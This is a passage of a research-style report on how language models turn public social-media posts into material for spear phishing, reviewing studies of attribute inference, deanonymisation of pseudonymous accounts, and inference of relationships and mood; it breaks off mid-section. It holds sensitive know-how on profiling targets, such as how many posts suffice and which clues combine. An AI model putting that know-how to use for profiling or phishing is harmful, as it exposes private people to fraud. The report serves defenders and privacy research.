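# AI analysis of public social-media posts in personalised phishing: evidence and defences

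## How public posts become material for a deception

Social engineering means getting people to give up information, money or access by deceiving them instead of breaking into their systems. Definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms range from tricking someone into revealing a password to winning a person's trust in order to commit fraud. Phishing is social engineering through a message, usually an email, from someone posing as a trustworthy sender. The attacker sends the same message to many people in generic phishing, but tailors it to the recipient in spear phishing. Pretexting is inventing a believable situation or identity to justify a request, whether by phone or in writing. These categories overlap, since a tailored email nearly always needs some pretext.

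Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches and through pretexting in 6%. The phishing figure combines generic and spear phishing.

Tailoring a phishing message requires facts about the recipient, and people publish many of these on social media. For most of the internet's history, a person had to read the posts, decide what was useful and write the message. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to analyse and produce text, can now do much of that work.

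### Why a message that fits is harder to doubt

The best account of why people fall for phishing emails comes from a workplace study, *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018). It looked at a NIST unit of about 70 staff who had been receiving simulated phishing emails since 2012. Click rates had varied for years without explanation, so in 2016 the researchers surveyed staff after three of the exercises. Of the 73 people sent a fake notice of an unpaid invoice, 15 (20.5%) clicked, as did 8 of the 69 sent a fake voicemail alert and 6 of the 66 sent a fake order confirmation.

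Whether people clicked depended mostly on whether the story matched their own work. Staff who paid vendors found the invoice believable, and one of them had spoken the day before to a new employee in accounts payable. Staff with no purchasing authority immediately wondered why they had received it. That doubt led them to reread the email, notice that the attachment was the wrong type, and look up the sender, who was not in the staff directory. The people who clicked had access to the same clues. A good fit seems to work less by making the email more persuasive than by giving people no reason to check it. It also changed what people worried about. Those who clicked feared missing a payment or failing to respond, while those who didn't click feared malware.

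The evidence is thin because only 22 people who clicked answered the surveys, and they were explaining a mistake shortly after making it. The emails also came from templates, so their fit with a recipient's circumstances was largely luck. An attacker who knows something about the recipient can write an email to fit.

NIST later built the idea into a rating method for training emails. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) rates how hard a phishing email is to detect using two components. The first is the number of visible cues, and the guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling errors and threatening language. The second is "premise alignment", or how well the story suits its audience's roles, workplace and current events. Language models can affect both because they write clean prose and can fit the story to the reader.

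### The four stages, done by hand

A spear-phishing attack has four general stages. The attacker collects public material about the target, summarises it in a profile, chooses a believable sender and pretext, and writes the message.

Attackers can use public posts in a deception without AI. *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns*, a December 2023 advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and allied agencies, describes a group almost certainly subordinate to Russia's security service, the FSB. Its operators searched social media and professional networking sites to learn a target's interests and real contacts. They opened email accounts in those contacts' names or set up fake profiles of respected experts. The first messages were often harmless, and the correspondence could continue for an extended period before the operators sent a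 link to a fake login page. The group targeted politicians, academics, defence organisations and think tanks, as one would expect when each target takes this much work.

### What software can find in a post

Text mining automatically extracts facts, topics, feelings or relationships from large amounts of text. Older tools generally used a separate program for each task. Suppose someone posts, "Third Sunday running at the Elm Road community garden with my sister Priya. My back is killing me but the tomatoes made it! Two weeks to the summer show."

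A name-finding program uses spelling and neighbouring words to label words as people, places, organisations or dates. It would mark Priya as a person and Elm Road as a place. A topic program, in its simplest form, discards words like "the" and "my" and counts the rest, so that over a few months of posts "garden" and "tomatoes" have the highest counts. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) found a method of this kind as effective as the more complex ones they tried. Sentiment analysis, which automatically estimates the attitude or emotion in a text, often meant scoring words as positive or negative. "Killing" would count against this post, even though the post is cheerful. Relationships came mostly from account data (who follows, tags or replies to whom), which can show that two people are close but not that they are sisters.

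A language model can identify the people, places, interests, mood and plans in a post with a single request. Because it processes the sentences together, it can connect "my sister" with "Priya" and treat the bad back as a gardener's joke. It can also infer personal facts that the author did not state, which is called attribute inference. Here it might guess that the author lives near Elm Road and has Sundays free. But the author may drive an hour to garden near Priya's house, and a model can state a wrong guess as fluently as a right one.

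Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, sort the cues that make a message look personal into five kinds: location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events. They drew these categories from 23 earlier papers on social engineering, which two people coded independently.

The garden post contains all five cues. The location is Elm Road, which narrows down where the author spends time and which local organisations the author would expect to hear from. The relationship cue is Priya, a name the author trusts. The interest is growing vegetables, which suggests what subjects the author would welcome a message about. The sentiment is tired good humour about a hobby, which affects the tone of a message more than its content. (Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues give the more worrying example of someone who vents about their workplace.) The event is the summer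 show. A message that refers to it is timely for two weeks but odd a month later, so an attacker who wants event cues has to work from recent posts.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts to gather material for a deception. They collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and measured how much each further post added. One measure was normalised entropy, roughly how varied the wording is as a fraction of the maximum possible (−Σ p log₂ p, where p is each word's share, divided by log₂ N, where N is the number of different words). It rose steeply over the first three posts and levelled off after the fifth, and by the tenth each new post added less than 0.01. Their conclusion is probably roughly right, but entropy doesn't measure how useful posts are for deception, and each further post kept adding about 0.6 new names or places.

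Little of each profile ended up in the emails that the models generated. The profiles averaged eight or nine distinct names, places and similar items. The emails contained between 17 and 50, but most of these were made up, and only one or two were real details about the person.

### History: automation before 2023, and Hazell's demonstration

Concern about the use of social-media data in deceptive messages arose long before language models could write competent emails. In 2007, researchers at Indiana University published an experiment with phishing messages based on data from social networking sites. Brown, Howe and colleagues (2008) examined how birthdays, friend lists and wall posts on Facebook could be used in what they called context-aware spam.

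Collection was the first stage to be automated. *Towards Automating Social Engineering Using Social Networking Sites* (Huber, Kowalski and colleagues, 2009) described a bot that searched Facebook for employees of five multinationals based in Sweden. The search took an average of 44 minutes per company, and Facebook never blocked the bot. Privacy settings limited it far more, and it could open 37.5% of the profiles it found for one company but only 1.36% for another. Ten students who exchanged messages with the bot put the probability that it was a machine at 85.1% on average, and five of them were certain after three replies. The average for a second account, where a human typed the answers, was 3.27%.

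*Honeybot, your man in the middle for automated social engineering* (Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues, 2010) describes an automated attack that exploited conversations between real people instead of generating its own. Recipients clicked up to 76.1% of the links sent this way. In 2011, Cosoi, of the security company BitDefender, wrote that researching targets still mostly required people and cost far more than it returned, but expected social networks and language processing to change that.

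Seymour and Tully built a program that picked a topic from a Twitter user's posts, generated a short message about it with a small neural network, and posted it at the hour when the user was usually active. Between 30% and 66% of its 90 messages drew a click; the range is wide because automated crawlers also open links. They then ran the program for two hours, without the timing feature, against a person sending ready-made messages to a chosen group. The program reached 819 targets and got at most 275 clicks (34%), while the person reached 129 and got 49 (38%). The program got more clicks because it sent more messages, but its topic-tailored messages were no more likely to be clicked than the person's ready-made ones.

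*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) brought language models into the discussion. Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of the members of parliament elected in the UK in 2019, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn each page into a short biography, and generated a different email for each of more than 600 members. GPT-3, an older model, produced a form letter, while GPT-4 included details of a member's career, languages and family background. Hazell had no formal training in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps.

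The exercise matters historically because it combined stages that earlier software had handled separately, but it is weaker evidence of danger than its reputation suggests. Hazell measured no responses, so the claim that the emails were realistic rests largely on the author's own reading of them. The targets were also members of parliament, whose tidy encyclopaedia entries are easier to work from than the scattered holiday photographs and complaints about trains that most people post.

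### What language models changed at each stage

Language models changed the collecting stage fairly little. Bots could already copy profiles in 2009, and the main obstacle was and still is access. Seymour and Tully's biggest bottleneck was Twitter's limit on automated requests. But a model can now write simple collection software for someone who can't program, as GPT-4 did for Hazell, and a model that handles images can turn photographs into text. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe what the pictures in their Instagram data showed, which a word-counting tool would have missed.

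AI appears to help most with building the profile. People who read posts by hand are slow and get bored, and older programs returned lists of names and frequent words that a person still had to interpret. A model returns a written summary that already connects the details.

People used to choose the sender and pretext, even in automated attacks. Huber and colleagues' bot, for example, used one invented student persona that its operator set up beforehand. A model can propose a different sender for every target, but models have not been especially good at this. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had a panel of models judge almost 18,000 generated emails on eight qualities. All five of the models that wrote the emails scored lowest on the sender's credibility, from 57% of emails for LLaMA 3.3 to 88% for GPT-4. LLaMA tended to sign with generic pseudonyms. All five models date from 2023 and 2024,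 so the weakness may well have shrunk since.

The most visible change is in the writing. Seymour and Tully chose Twitter partly because its users tolerate broken English in short messages, and their network's messages depended on that tolerance. Current models write at any length, can imitate the target's tone, and have cut the cost of a tailored message to a few cents or less.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

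People discussing AI and phishing often confuse three questions: whether a model can infer a fact about someone from their public posts, whether that fact makes a message more convincing, and whether the attack succeeds more often as a result. Answering yes to one of these does not settle the next.

Researchers can test a model's inferences about people by checking its guesses, such as where someone lives, against the truth. A high score across dozens of attributes may still matter less for phishing than it seems, because a message uses only one or two of them and an attacker can pick the safest. A wrong guess may alert the target. NIST staff who had no purchasing authority became suspicious of an invoice because it didn't fit their role.

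Studies usually measure how convincing a message is by asking people to rate it, and the result depends on who the raters are. In Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' user study, volunteers judged emails written about somebody else. The researchers state that they measured plausibility to a neutral reader, not the success of an attack. A neutral reader can see that an email looks personal, but can't tell whether the target would be reassured or alarmed to find a familiar name in it.

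Measuring a message's success means counting what targets do, ideally after randomly sending each of them one of two versions that differ only in the fact taken from their posts. Seymour and Tully counted clicks, but their program and the person it was compared with differed in wording and pace as well as in tailoring, so the result doesn't show how much the topic contributed. A click also doesn't mean that anything was stolen. For example, a passkey or other phishing-resistant login does not work on a fake site, even when the message has completely fooled the user.

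## Benchmarks of what models infer about a person's life and interests

Researchers use standard tests, called benchmarks, to compare how well models infer personal details from posts, a task known as attribute inference. They start with the post histories of people whose age, job, home town and other details they already know. They give a model one person's posts, ask it to guess each detail, and mark the guesses using a matching rule. The rule specifies, for example, whether "early thirties" counts as correct for someone who is 34. The score is usually the share of details the model gets right.

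The correct answers are the hardest part of a benchmark to get, because researchers can't check a guess about a fact that someone has kept private. Researchers therefore label each person by reading their posts, look for people who have stated the fact elsewhere, or invent people, and a high score means something different in each case.

### The Reddit study that set the pattern

Earlier research on profiling authors mostly used programs trained to guess one or two attributes, such as age and gender. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) tested general-purpose language models on eight at once: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The study sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. Later benchmarks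 have followed its design.

The researchers read the comments themselves, which took about 112 hours, rather than asking the users for the answers. They recorded every attribute they could work out, how certain they were, and how hard it had been to work out. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models got only the text.

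In one example of a slight clue, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. GPT-4 performed best of the nine models. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), less well on location (86.2%) and occupation (71.6%), and worst on income (62.5%).

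The 85.5% measures GPT-4's agreement with human readers, so if a reader and GPT-4 both take a joke seriously, the guess counts as correct. The readers assigned only 1,184 labels, or a little over two of the eight attributes per profile, and facts they couldn't find don't affect the score. GPT-4 could infer most of what a careful reader could, but even a careful reader could infer only a limited part of what there is to know about someone.

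Staab and colleagues kept the real profiles private because of what they contained. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, introduced SynthPAI, a substitute in which language-model agents play invented people and write Reddit-style comments. It has over 7,800 comments, according to Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. The correct answers are certain because the researchers know each invented person's profile, but invented people may not reveal personal details in the way real people do.

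### Which posts give the answer away

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) used both synthetic and real histories. The system reads posts one at a time and builds a knowledge graph, a network of notes about the people, places and activities in the posts and how they connect. Each note links to the post it came from. When the system guesses an attribute, it cites the notes it relied on, so a person can trace the guess back to particular posts.

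On 700 facts about 269 SynthPAI users, GraphProfiler got 86.7% right across the same eight attributes. The simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives a model all the text and asks for a profile, got 88.7%. AutoProfiler, which divides the work among several model agents, got 88.3%. (Khan and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but "attack" here means a guess about a person, and nobody received a message.)

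The real histories came from 208 Reddit users with 93,591 comments between them. Here the researchers tested only age and sex, which the users had given in a tag beside their usernames. GraphProfiler got 84.6% right, against 92.1% for the simple method and 57.0% for AutoProfiler. AutoProfiler scored low mostly because it completed only 144 of the 208 histories. On the 143 users that all three systems could handle, it got 82.2%, against 85.3% for GraphProfiler and 94.8% for the simple method. So the extra machinery added traceability and the ability to handle very long histories, but did not improve accuracy.

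These scores depend on a generous matching rule. An age range counts as correct if it contains the right age, and the right country counts as correct when the true answer is a city. Income has only four bands. This scoring is reasonable for a study of privacy, but knowing that someone lives in Canada gives an attacker almost nothing to write about. Sex is also a poor test of skill, since random guessing would get about half of the answers right.

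All three systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the comparison between them is fair, but the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. The small gap between the 85.5% from 2023 and the 88.7% from 2026 is not evidence that progress has stalled, because the two studies used different data and matching rules, and their models are only about a year apart.

The more useful finding for defenders is that the guesses relied on few posts. On the real Reddit data, models cited a median of 2.6% of a user's posts when guessing age and 3.1% when guessing sex. The average history had 450 comments, so 3% is about 13. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only the cited posts, it recovered the attribute in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% when it was given the same number of random posts from the same person. The cited posts are therefore the obvious ones to delete or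 reword, although others in a long history may reveal the same fact.

### Clues that work only in combination

A screenshot of a delivery map, a photo of a snack shop and a complaint about a station may each be harmless, but together they can narrow down where someone lives. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SopriBench, a benchmark built around this problem, with 50 invented users, 500 posts and 1,569 images. The researchers first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle-sharing app, to see how people reveal personal information. A language model then wrote a hidden profile for each invented user, chose which facts to leak, and spread the clues across ten posts. Human annotators revised the images.

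Of the 781 leaked facts in SopriBench, 8.0% are explicit, 28.6% are implicit, and 63.4% come out only when someone combines several posts. The 63.4% reflects how the researchers and their model planned the clues, so it isn't a finding about social media. Peng and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't estimate how common such leaks are on real platforms.

They also built a system for the test, called Argus. It keeps a list of tentative guesses and looks for evidence on each one in other posts, in text visible in the images, and in web and map searches. It reports a guess only once it has enough support, and otherwise leaves the question open until another post adds evidence. Argus ran on newer models than GraphProfiler, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.55 on the researchers' privacy exposure score (PES), while the best baseline, a single agent with the same search tools, scored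 0.44. The gap was widest on facts that required several posts, at 0.56 against 0.39. A baseline that read only the text scored 0.22 overall, so much of the information was in the images.

The score takes account of how specific and how sensitive each correct guess is:

PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

The sums run over all the leaked facts. For each fact, g measures how specific the guess is, from 0 for a wrong or missing guess to 1 for one as precise as the true answer. The right city scores higher than the right country but lower than the right street. The weight s measures how sensitive the fact is for that person, from 1 to 5. Plain accuracy counts every guess with g above zero as a hit, regardless of how specific the guess is or how sensitive the fact is.

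Suppose an invented nurse grows vegetables and has given away three facts. The values below are invented too.

| Fact | s | Model A's guess | g | Model B's guess | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows vegetables | 1 | Grows vegetables | 1 | None | 0 |
| Hospital nurse | 2 | Works in health care | 0.5 | Hospital nurse | 1 |
| Lives on a certain street | 5 | The right city | 0.6 | The right district | 0.8 |

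Model A gets all three facts at least partly right, so its plain accuracy is 100%. Its exposure score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 5) / (1 + 2 + 5) = 5/8, or about 0.63. Model B misses the hobby, so its accuracy is only 67%. Its exposure score is higher, though, at (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0.8 × 5) / 8 = 6/8, or 0.75, because it comes closer to the nurse's home.

The same reversal happened in the experiments. When Peng and colleagues removed the step in which Argus verifies evidence, its plain accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Without the check, Argus made more broad guesses that were technically right.

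The exposure score measures privacy better than plain accuracy does, but it doesn't measure how useful a detail is to a phisher. Someone trying to write a believable message to the nurse might well find the detail about vegetables more useful than the district. The score also covers only the facts that the benchmark's designers chose to leak, so it doesn't penalise a model for making up others.

### Interests, especially recent ones

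Hobbies probably matter more for a tailored message than income bands do, and models are worse at inferring them. For *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected the timelines of 171 ordinary social-media users, with an average of 177 posts each. A language model listed each person's interests based on the posts, and trained annotators checked the lists and changed about 12% of the entries. The final lists contain 2,597 interests in seven broad areas, such as pets, gaming, and food and drink.

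The researchers scored models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of the true answers it finds. On 100 of the users, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.84 at identifying the broad areas a person cared about. Its best score for specific interests was 0.41, with about half of its guesses right and about a third of the real interests found. The most common fault across models was merging several specific interests into a general one. As a result, when given a whole timeline at once, they listed an average of 1.5 interests per area, compared with the annotators' 3.4.

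A low F1 score offers limited reassurance, because a phishing message needs only one good topic. The share of wrong guesses matters more, though some guesses marked wrong were probably too broad to match an entry on the list rather than false.

Recent interests, meaning those concentrated in the last 90 days, were the hardest to infer. GPT-5.4's best F1 for these was 0.12. Models had the date of every post but mostly treated each interest as long-standing. This ought to make timely messages harder to automate, but the annotators agreed only moderately on which interests were recent, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid the problem by collecting only the last week or two of posts.

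### How many posts are enough

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues based their estimate that 10 to 15 posts are enough on measurements of the posts themselves. They did not check whether anyone could infer anything correctly from those posts. They picked 200 Instagram accounts at random from 10,000 public ones that Meta's CrowdTangle tool returned in July 2024. They then took up to 20 posts per account from the preceding year and tracked three quantities as they added each post.

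Variety of wording, the entropy measure described earlier, levelled off first. The range of things that people named (people, organisations, places, dates and so on) levelled off slightly later, between posts 8 and 12 for the most common kinds. The number of names that hadn't appeared before never levelled off. So the finding that new information runs out after 10 to 15 posts holds for vocabulary and kinds of detail, but not for the details themselves. The researchers set the upper figure at 15 to allow for people whose posts contain little information.

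The sample can't show what a longer history would add, because collection stopped at 20 posts and half of the accounts had fewer. Other studies suggest that it could add a lot. In Khan and colleagues' Reddit data, a typical guess relied on about a dozen comments, which could be anywhere in a history of hundreds, so the latest 15 might include none of them. GPT-5.4 did poorly at inferring specific interests even with well over a hundred posts. Ten to fifteen posts are probably enough to find one subject for a message but too few for a reliable profile.

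### Invented facts and mistaken identity

Most of these benchmarks score models on a fixed list of facts, so they reveal little about what else a model might claim. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models that write personalised content for users, and between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user had no support in the information it had. The models were acting as helpful assistants with a memory, and the rate may differ for a model that reads someone's posts. Still, the result suggests that a fluent profile can contain many invented claims that an accuracy score would not reveal.

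The best way to check what a model infers about people is to ask them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-4.1 search the public web for information about 30 volunteers, who then checked every item about themselves. The agent found an average of 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of the facts it reported, but only 70.4% of the web links were correct. Chen and colleagues say that about half of the volunteers were scholars, whose careers are unusually well documented online, and they treat the results as a likely upper bound.

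The agent had to find its targets first, whereas most benchmarks give the model a set of posts that all belong to one person. An attacker who starts with a name from a staff list has to work out which of several accounts is the right one. Chen and colleagues point out that a name like John Smith takes extensive effort to match to the right person, while a distinctive username can identify someone across platforms almost at once.

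Legitimate tools also have difficulty telling apart people who share a name. *mimeo* (2026) describes software that compiles the public work of well-known experts. It checks whether a name is ambiguous before collecting anything, since it might otherwise merge an economist with a basketball coach. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent reviewed 100 pairs of matched names. It declined to judge 31, mostly pairs where the name was obscure or shared by several people or places. It agreed with the reference answer on 64 of the other 69, and most of the five disagreements involved namesakes.

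For phishing, mistaken identity is worse than an ordinary wrong guess. A model that gets someone's hobby wrong may still get the rest of the profile right, but if it reads the wrong John Smith's posts, the whole profile describes someone else. Because the details are consistent with each other, the profile alone doesn't reveal the error.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to named people

People often write more freely under a pseudonym, and an attacker can't easily use those posts without knowing whose they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. Broadly, a model summarises what the account reveals about its owner, looks for people who fit, compares the best candidates, and gives no answer if none fits well enough.

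In one test, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each account to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. In a larger test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the researchers limited it to high-confidence answers, so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method, which compares listed details such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

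That is a very large improvement, but the conditions favoured the system. These users had made the connection public, so they had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. Every LinkedIn profile in the larger test also had a matching account, whereas many real people have none, and any match a system proposes for them is wrong.

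The researchers also tested their agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had already published, in which scientists discussed their use of AI. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged 9 of those names to be right, though they could not be certain. Research projects are distinctive, so these scientists too were fairly easy to identify.

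Accounts are much easier to link when their owner writes more. The researchers split the posts of Reddit film fans into two artificial accounts per person and tried to match them again using only the films discussed. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system linked 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Writing style may also help a model tell whether posts are by the same person. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4 twenty of a Twitter user's posts and asked whether other posts were by the same person. Its F1 was about 0.85, and it did just as well on posts from after its training data ended, so it wasn't relying on memory. Tsaprazlis and colleagues ran a similar test on podcast transcripts, without audio. When the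 two samples came from different episodes, the better models had an error rate between 25% and 29%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neither result means that writing style alone can identify one person among many accounts. In a pool of 89,000 accounts, a system that wrongly accepts a quarter of non-matching pairs would return more than 22,000 false matches, and one that wrongly accepts 1% would still return about 890. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that, at that 1% rate, one model caught more than twice as many true matches as another with a nearly identical average score. Results at low false-match rates therefore matter much more than average scores when judging the risk to pseudonymous users.

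## Studies of inferring relationships, mood and personality

No record shows how much one person trusts another, how someone felt on a given day, or how outgoing they are, so researchers cannot check guesses about these things as they often can with occupation, which may appear in a public record. Instead, they ask the people concerned or ask outsiders to judge. A model that agrees with outsiders may still be wrong about the person.

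### Connection, closeness and trust

Sociologists use the term "tie strength" for the closeness of a relationship. Mark Granovetter, who introduced the idea in 1973, described it as a combination of time, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and reciprocal favours.

Social-media accounts contain only traces of people's relationships. A list of friends or followers shows who is connected to whom, but not whether a contact is a spouse or a classmate from twenty years ago. Photo tags and shared events suggest that two people have met in person. Comments and replies take some effort, so they are better evidence of closeness than a follow. *With whom do you feel most intimate?* describes earlier research in which Facebook users commented on close friends' posts and chatted with them, but only read the updates of people they were less close to. According to the research reviewed in *Ego Network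 Structure in Online Social Networks* (2022), the best single sign of closeness seems to be how often two people interact.

Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, use a definition of trust from psychology, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well. Trust depends on the subject, so a person might take career advice from a LinkedIn contact but not financial advice from someone on Instagram. It can also collapse after a single deception, while years of friendly comments stay online. A contact list therefore shows a connection, and frequent replies suggest closeness, but neither shows whether someone would act on a particular request from a contact.

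### Predicting close ties on Facebook

Gilbert and Karahalios (2009) started this line of work with *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*. In a laboratory, 35 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, used sliders to rate a random selection of their Facebook friends, covering 2,184 friendships in total. Meanwhile, a script collected more than 70 variables about each friendship, such as the days since the pair last communicated, the number of words they had exchanged and the number of friends they shared.

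A mostly linear model, which gives each variable a weight and adds them up, predicted the strength of a friendship to within 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers divided friendships into strong and weak at the average rating, the model classified 87.2% correctly. They didn't test it on friendships left out of the fitting, arguing that this was unnecessary for such a constrained model. With that many variables and only 35 people, the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

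A later study, *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API*, got a much lower result using 18 variables that Facebook made available to outside apps. Its model separated strong from weak ties with 65.9% accuracy across 1,728 friendships rated by 90 participants. It reached 86.3% at separating very strong ties from the rest, but if very strong ties are rare, a model can score well on this task by rarely predicting one.

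Gilbert and Karahalios also asked participants how they would feel about asking the friend to lend them $100 or more, which is close to a question about trust. The model fitted these answers about as well as it fitted the general ratings of closeness, but the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.69. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.) Closeness therefore accounted for about 48% of the variation in how people felt about asking for a loan. Ratings of how helpful the friend would be in a job search had a correlation of 0.40 with the loan answers, so they accounted for 16% of the variation. Even a perfect measure of closeness would leave a lot unknown about who trusts whom with what.

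Interviews about the model's worst errors show what the data missed. One participant rated an old school friend 0.96 and said that they trusted each other, but the model predicted 0.47 because the two mostly used email, phone and instant messages. Another participant kept in touch with a former neighbour through the Facebook account of the neighbour's three-year-old son. The model also overestimated some relationships. It predicted 0.44 for a Facebook friend whom the participant barely knew and had rated 0, because the two had a few dozen friends in common.

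Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, had better data because they could count what people did on Facebook over six months. They asked users to name their closest friends in real life, then compared 789 pairs of closest friends with 789 other pairs of friends. Users had commented an average of 37.5 times on their closest friend's posts and other items, compared with 2.0 times for the other friend. A model using all the variables classified 84% of pairs correctly, and adding up the interactions classified 82% correctly. Having attended the same school or worked for the same employer contributed little.

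Private messages were no more informative than posts on a friend's Facebook wall. A model using only messages was right 75% of the time, and one using only wall posts 76%. This matters for phishing because an outsider can't normally read private messages. But the wall posts were visible to the recipient's friends, not necessarily to everyone, so a stranger might not have been able to see them either.

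The 84% also depends on having equal numbers of closest friends and others, which real friend lists don't have. The model recognised 74% of the closest friends and wrongly picked 6% of the others. For someone with 150 Facebook friends, including one closest friend, it would wrongly pick about nine people and miss the right one about a quarter of the time. It would therefore be poor at identifying the closest friend, but its picks would still make quite a good shortlist, since the other nine are probably people the target often talks to.

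### What language models add

Language models can also use what people write to each other. Recent studies have tested whether models can work out a relationship that nobody states, which is harder than reading it from a caption such as "my sister Priya".

*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on transcripts of 607 real face-to-face conversations between people whose relationship the researchers knew. The model judged whether the speakers already knew each other, and was right 67.7% of the time when asked once. The best of several methods in which copies of the model debated or competed raised this to 71.2%. Answering "familiar" every time would have scored higher, because 72.7% of the pairs did know each other. But the model recognised some of the strangers, which that strategy can't do, so it was picking up some signal from the transcripts.

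The model was worse at identifying the type of relationship. For the 441 pairs who knew each other, the best method gave the right type 46.0% of the time, while answering "friends" for every pair would have been right 62% of the time. When asked once, the model recognised 2 of the 102 family pairs. Guan and colleagues also tried versions of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, but these did worse than GPT-5 mini.

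*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by removing the topic as a clue. All 96 pairs, half of them strangers, were discussing a "would you rather" question, and the models got 20 seconds of each conversation. The best of the 26 models was right 56.2% of the time from the transcript alone, which is not reliably better than chance. It mostly answered "strangers" and recognised only 21% of the pairs who knew each other. Human readers did no better, averaging 49.9%. Both models and humans did better with sound, and the best model reached 66.7%.

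These results suggest that models can't infer much about closeness from the way people talk when the words don't reveal it. They are weaker evidence about social media, where people often announce their relationships in birthday greetings and photo captions. Neither study used posts or measured how strong a tie was or whether one person trusted the other. The Facebook studies are old but more relevant to those questions.

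The tone of messages between two people can mislead as a clue to their relationship, since friends may often complain to each other about their trains. Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction*, point out that an existing method would misread such friends, because it runs sentiment analysis on the messages between two people and classes the relationship as negative if more than one in five is negative. Bombino and colleagues instead asked models whether a comment praised or attacked the person it was addressed to, regardless of its subject.

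GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest mistakes. It got 36 of 298 Reddit comments wrong when labelling praise (12%), and 54 of 340 comments from Reddit and Wikipedia discussion pages wrong when labelling attacks (16%). All seven human annotators agreed on praise for only 21% of the comments, and nearly half of the model's mistakes were on comments where the annotators had split four to three. The researchers haven't yet combined these labels into a judgement about a whole relationship, so the accuracy of that step is unknown.

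### Mood, and how it differs from attitude

Many researchers now rate sentiment on two scales instead of sorting texts into positive and negative. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from sluggish to excited. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, for example, but an angry person has much higher arousal.

Most research on emotion in posts and reviews tests models against the impressions of outside readers or a substitute such as a star rating. A high score then means that the model judges a post much as other people do. A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 2, used the stricter standard of the writers' own ratings. US service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" in an essay or a list of words, and rated their valence and arousal at the same time.

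*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first overall among 25 teams at estimating these ratings. The researchers showed GPT-5 example texts with the writers' ratings, asked it to name the emotion in each new text, and converted the names into numbers. Its estimates correlated with the writers' own ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. Its valence estimates were off by about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

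An attacker reading posts would probably do worse. These people had been asked to describe their feelings, whereas a post may not mention them. The system also had earlier ratings from some of the same writers, which an attacker would not have. Hryhoryeva and colleagues say its good result for arousal came largely from those writers.

Posts bring other difficulties as well:

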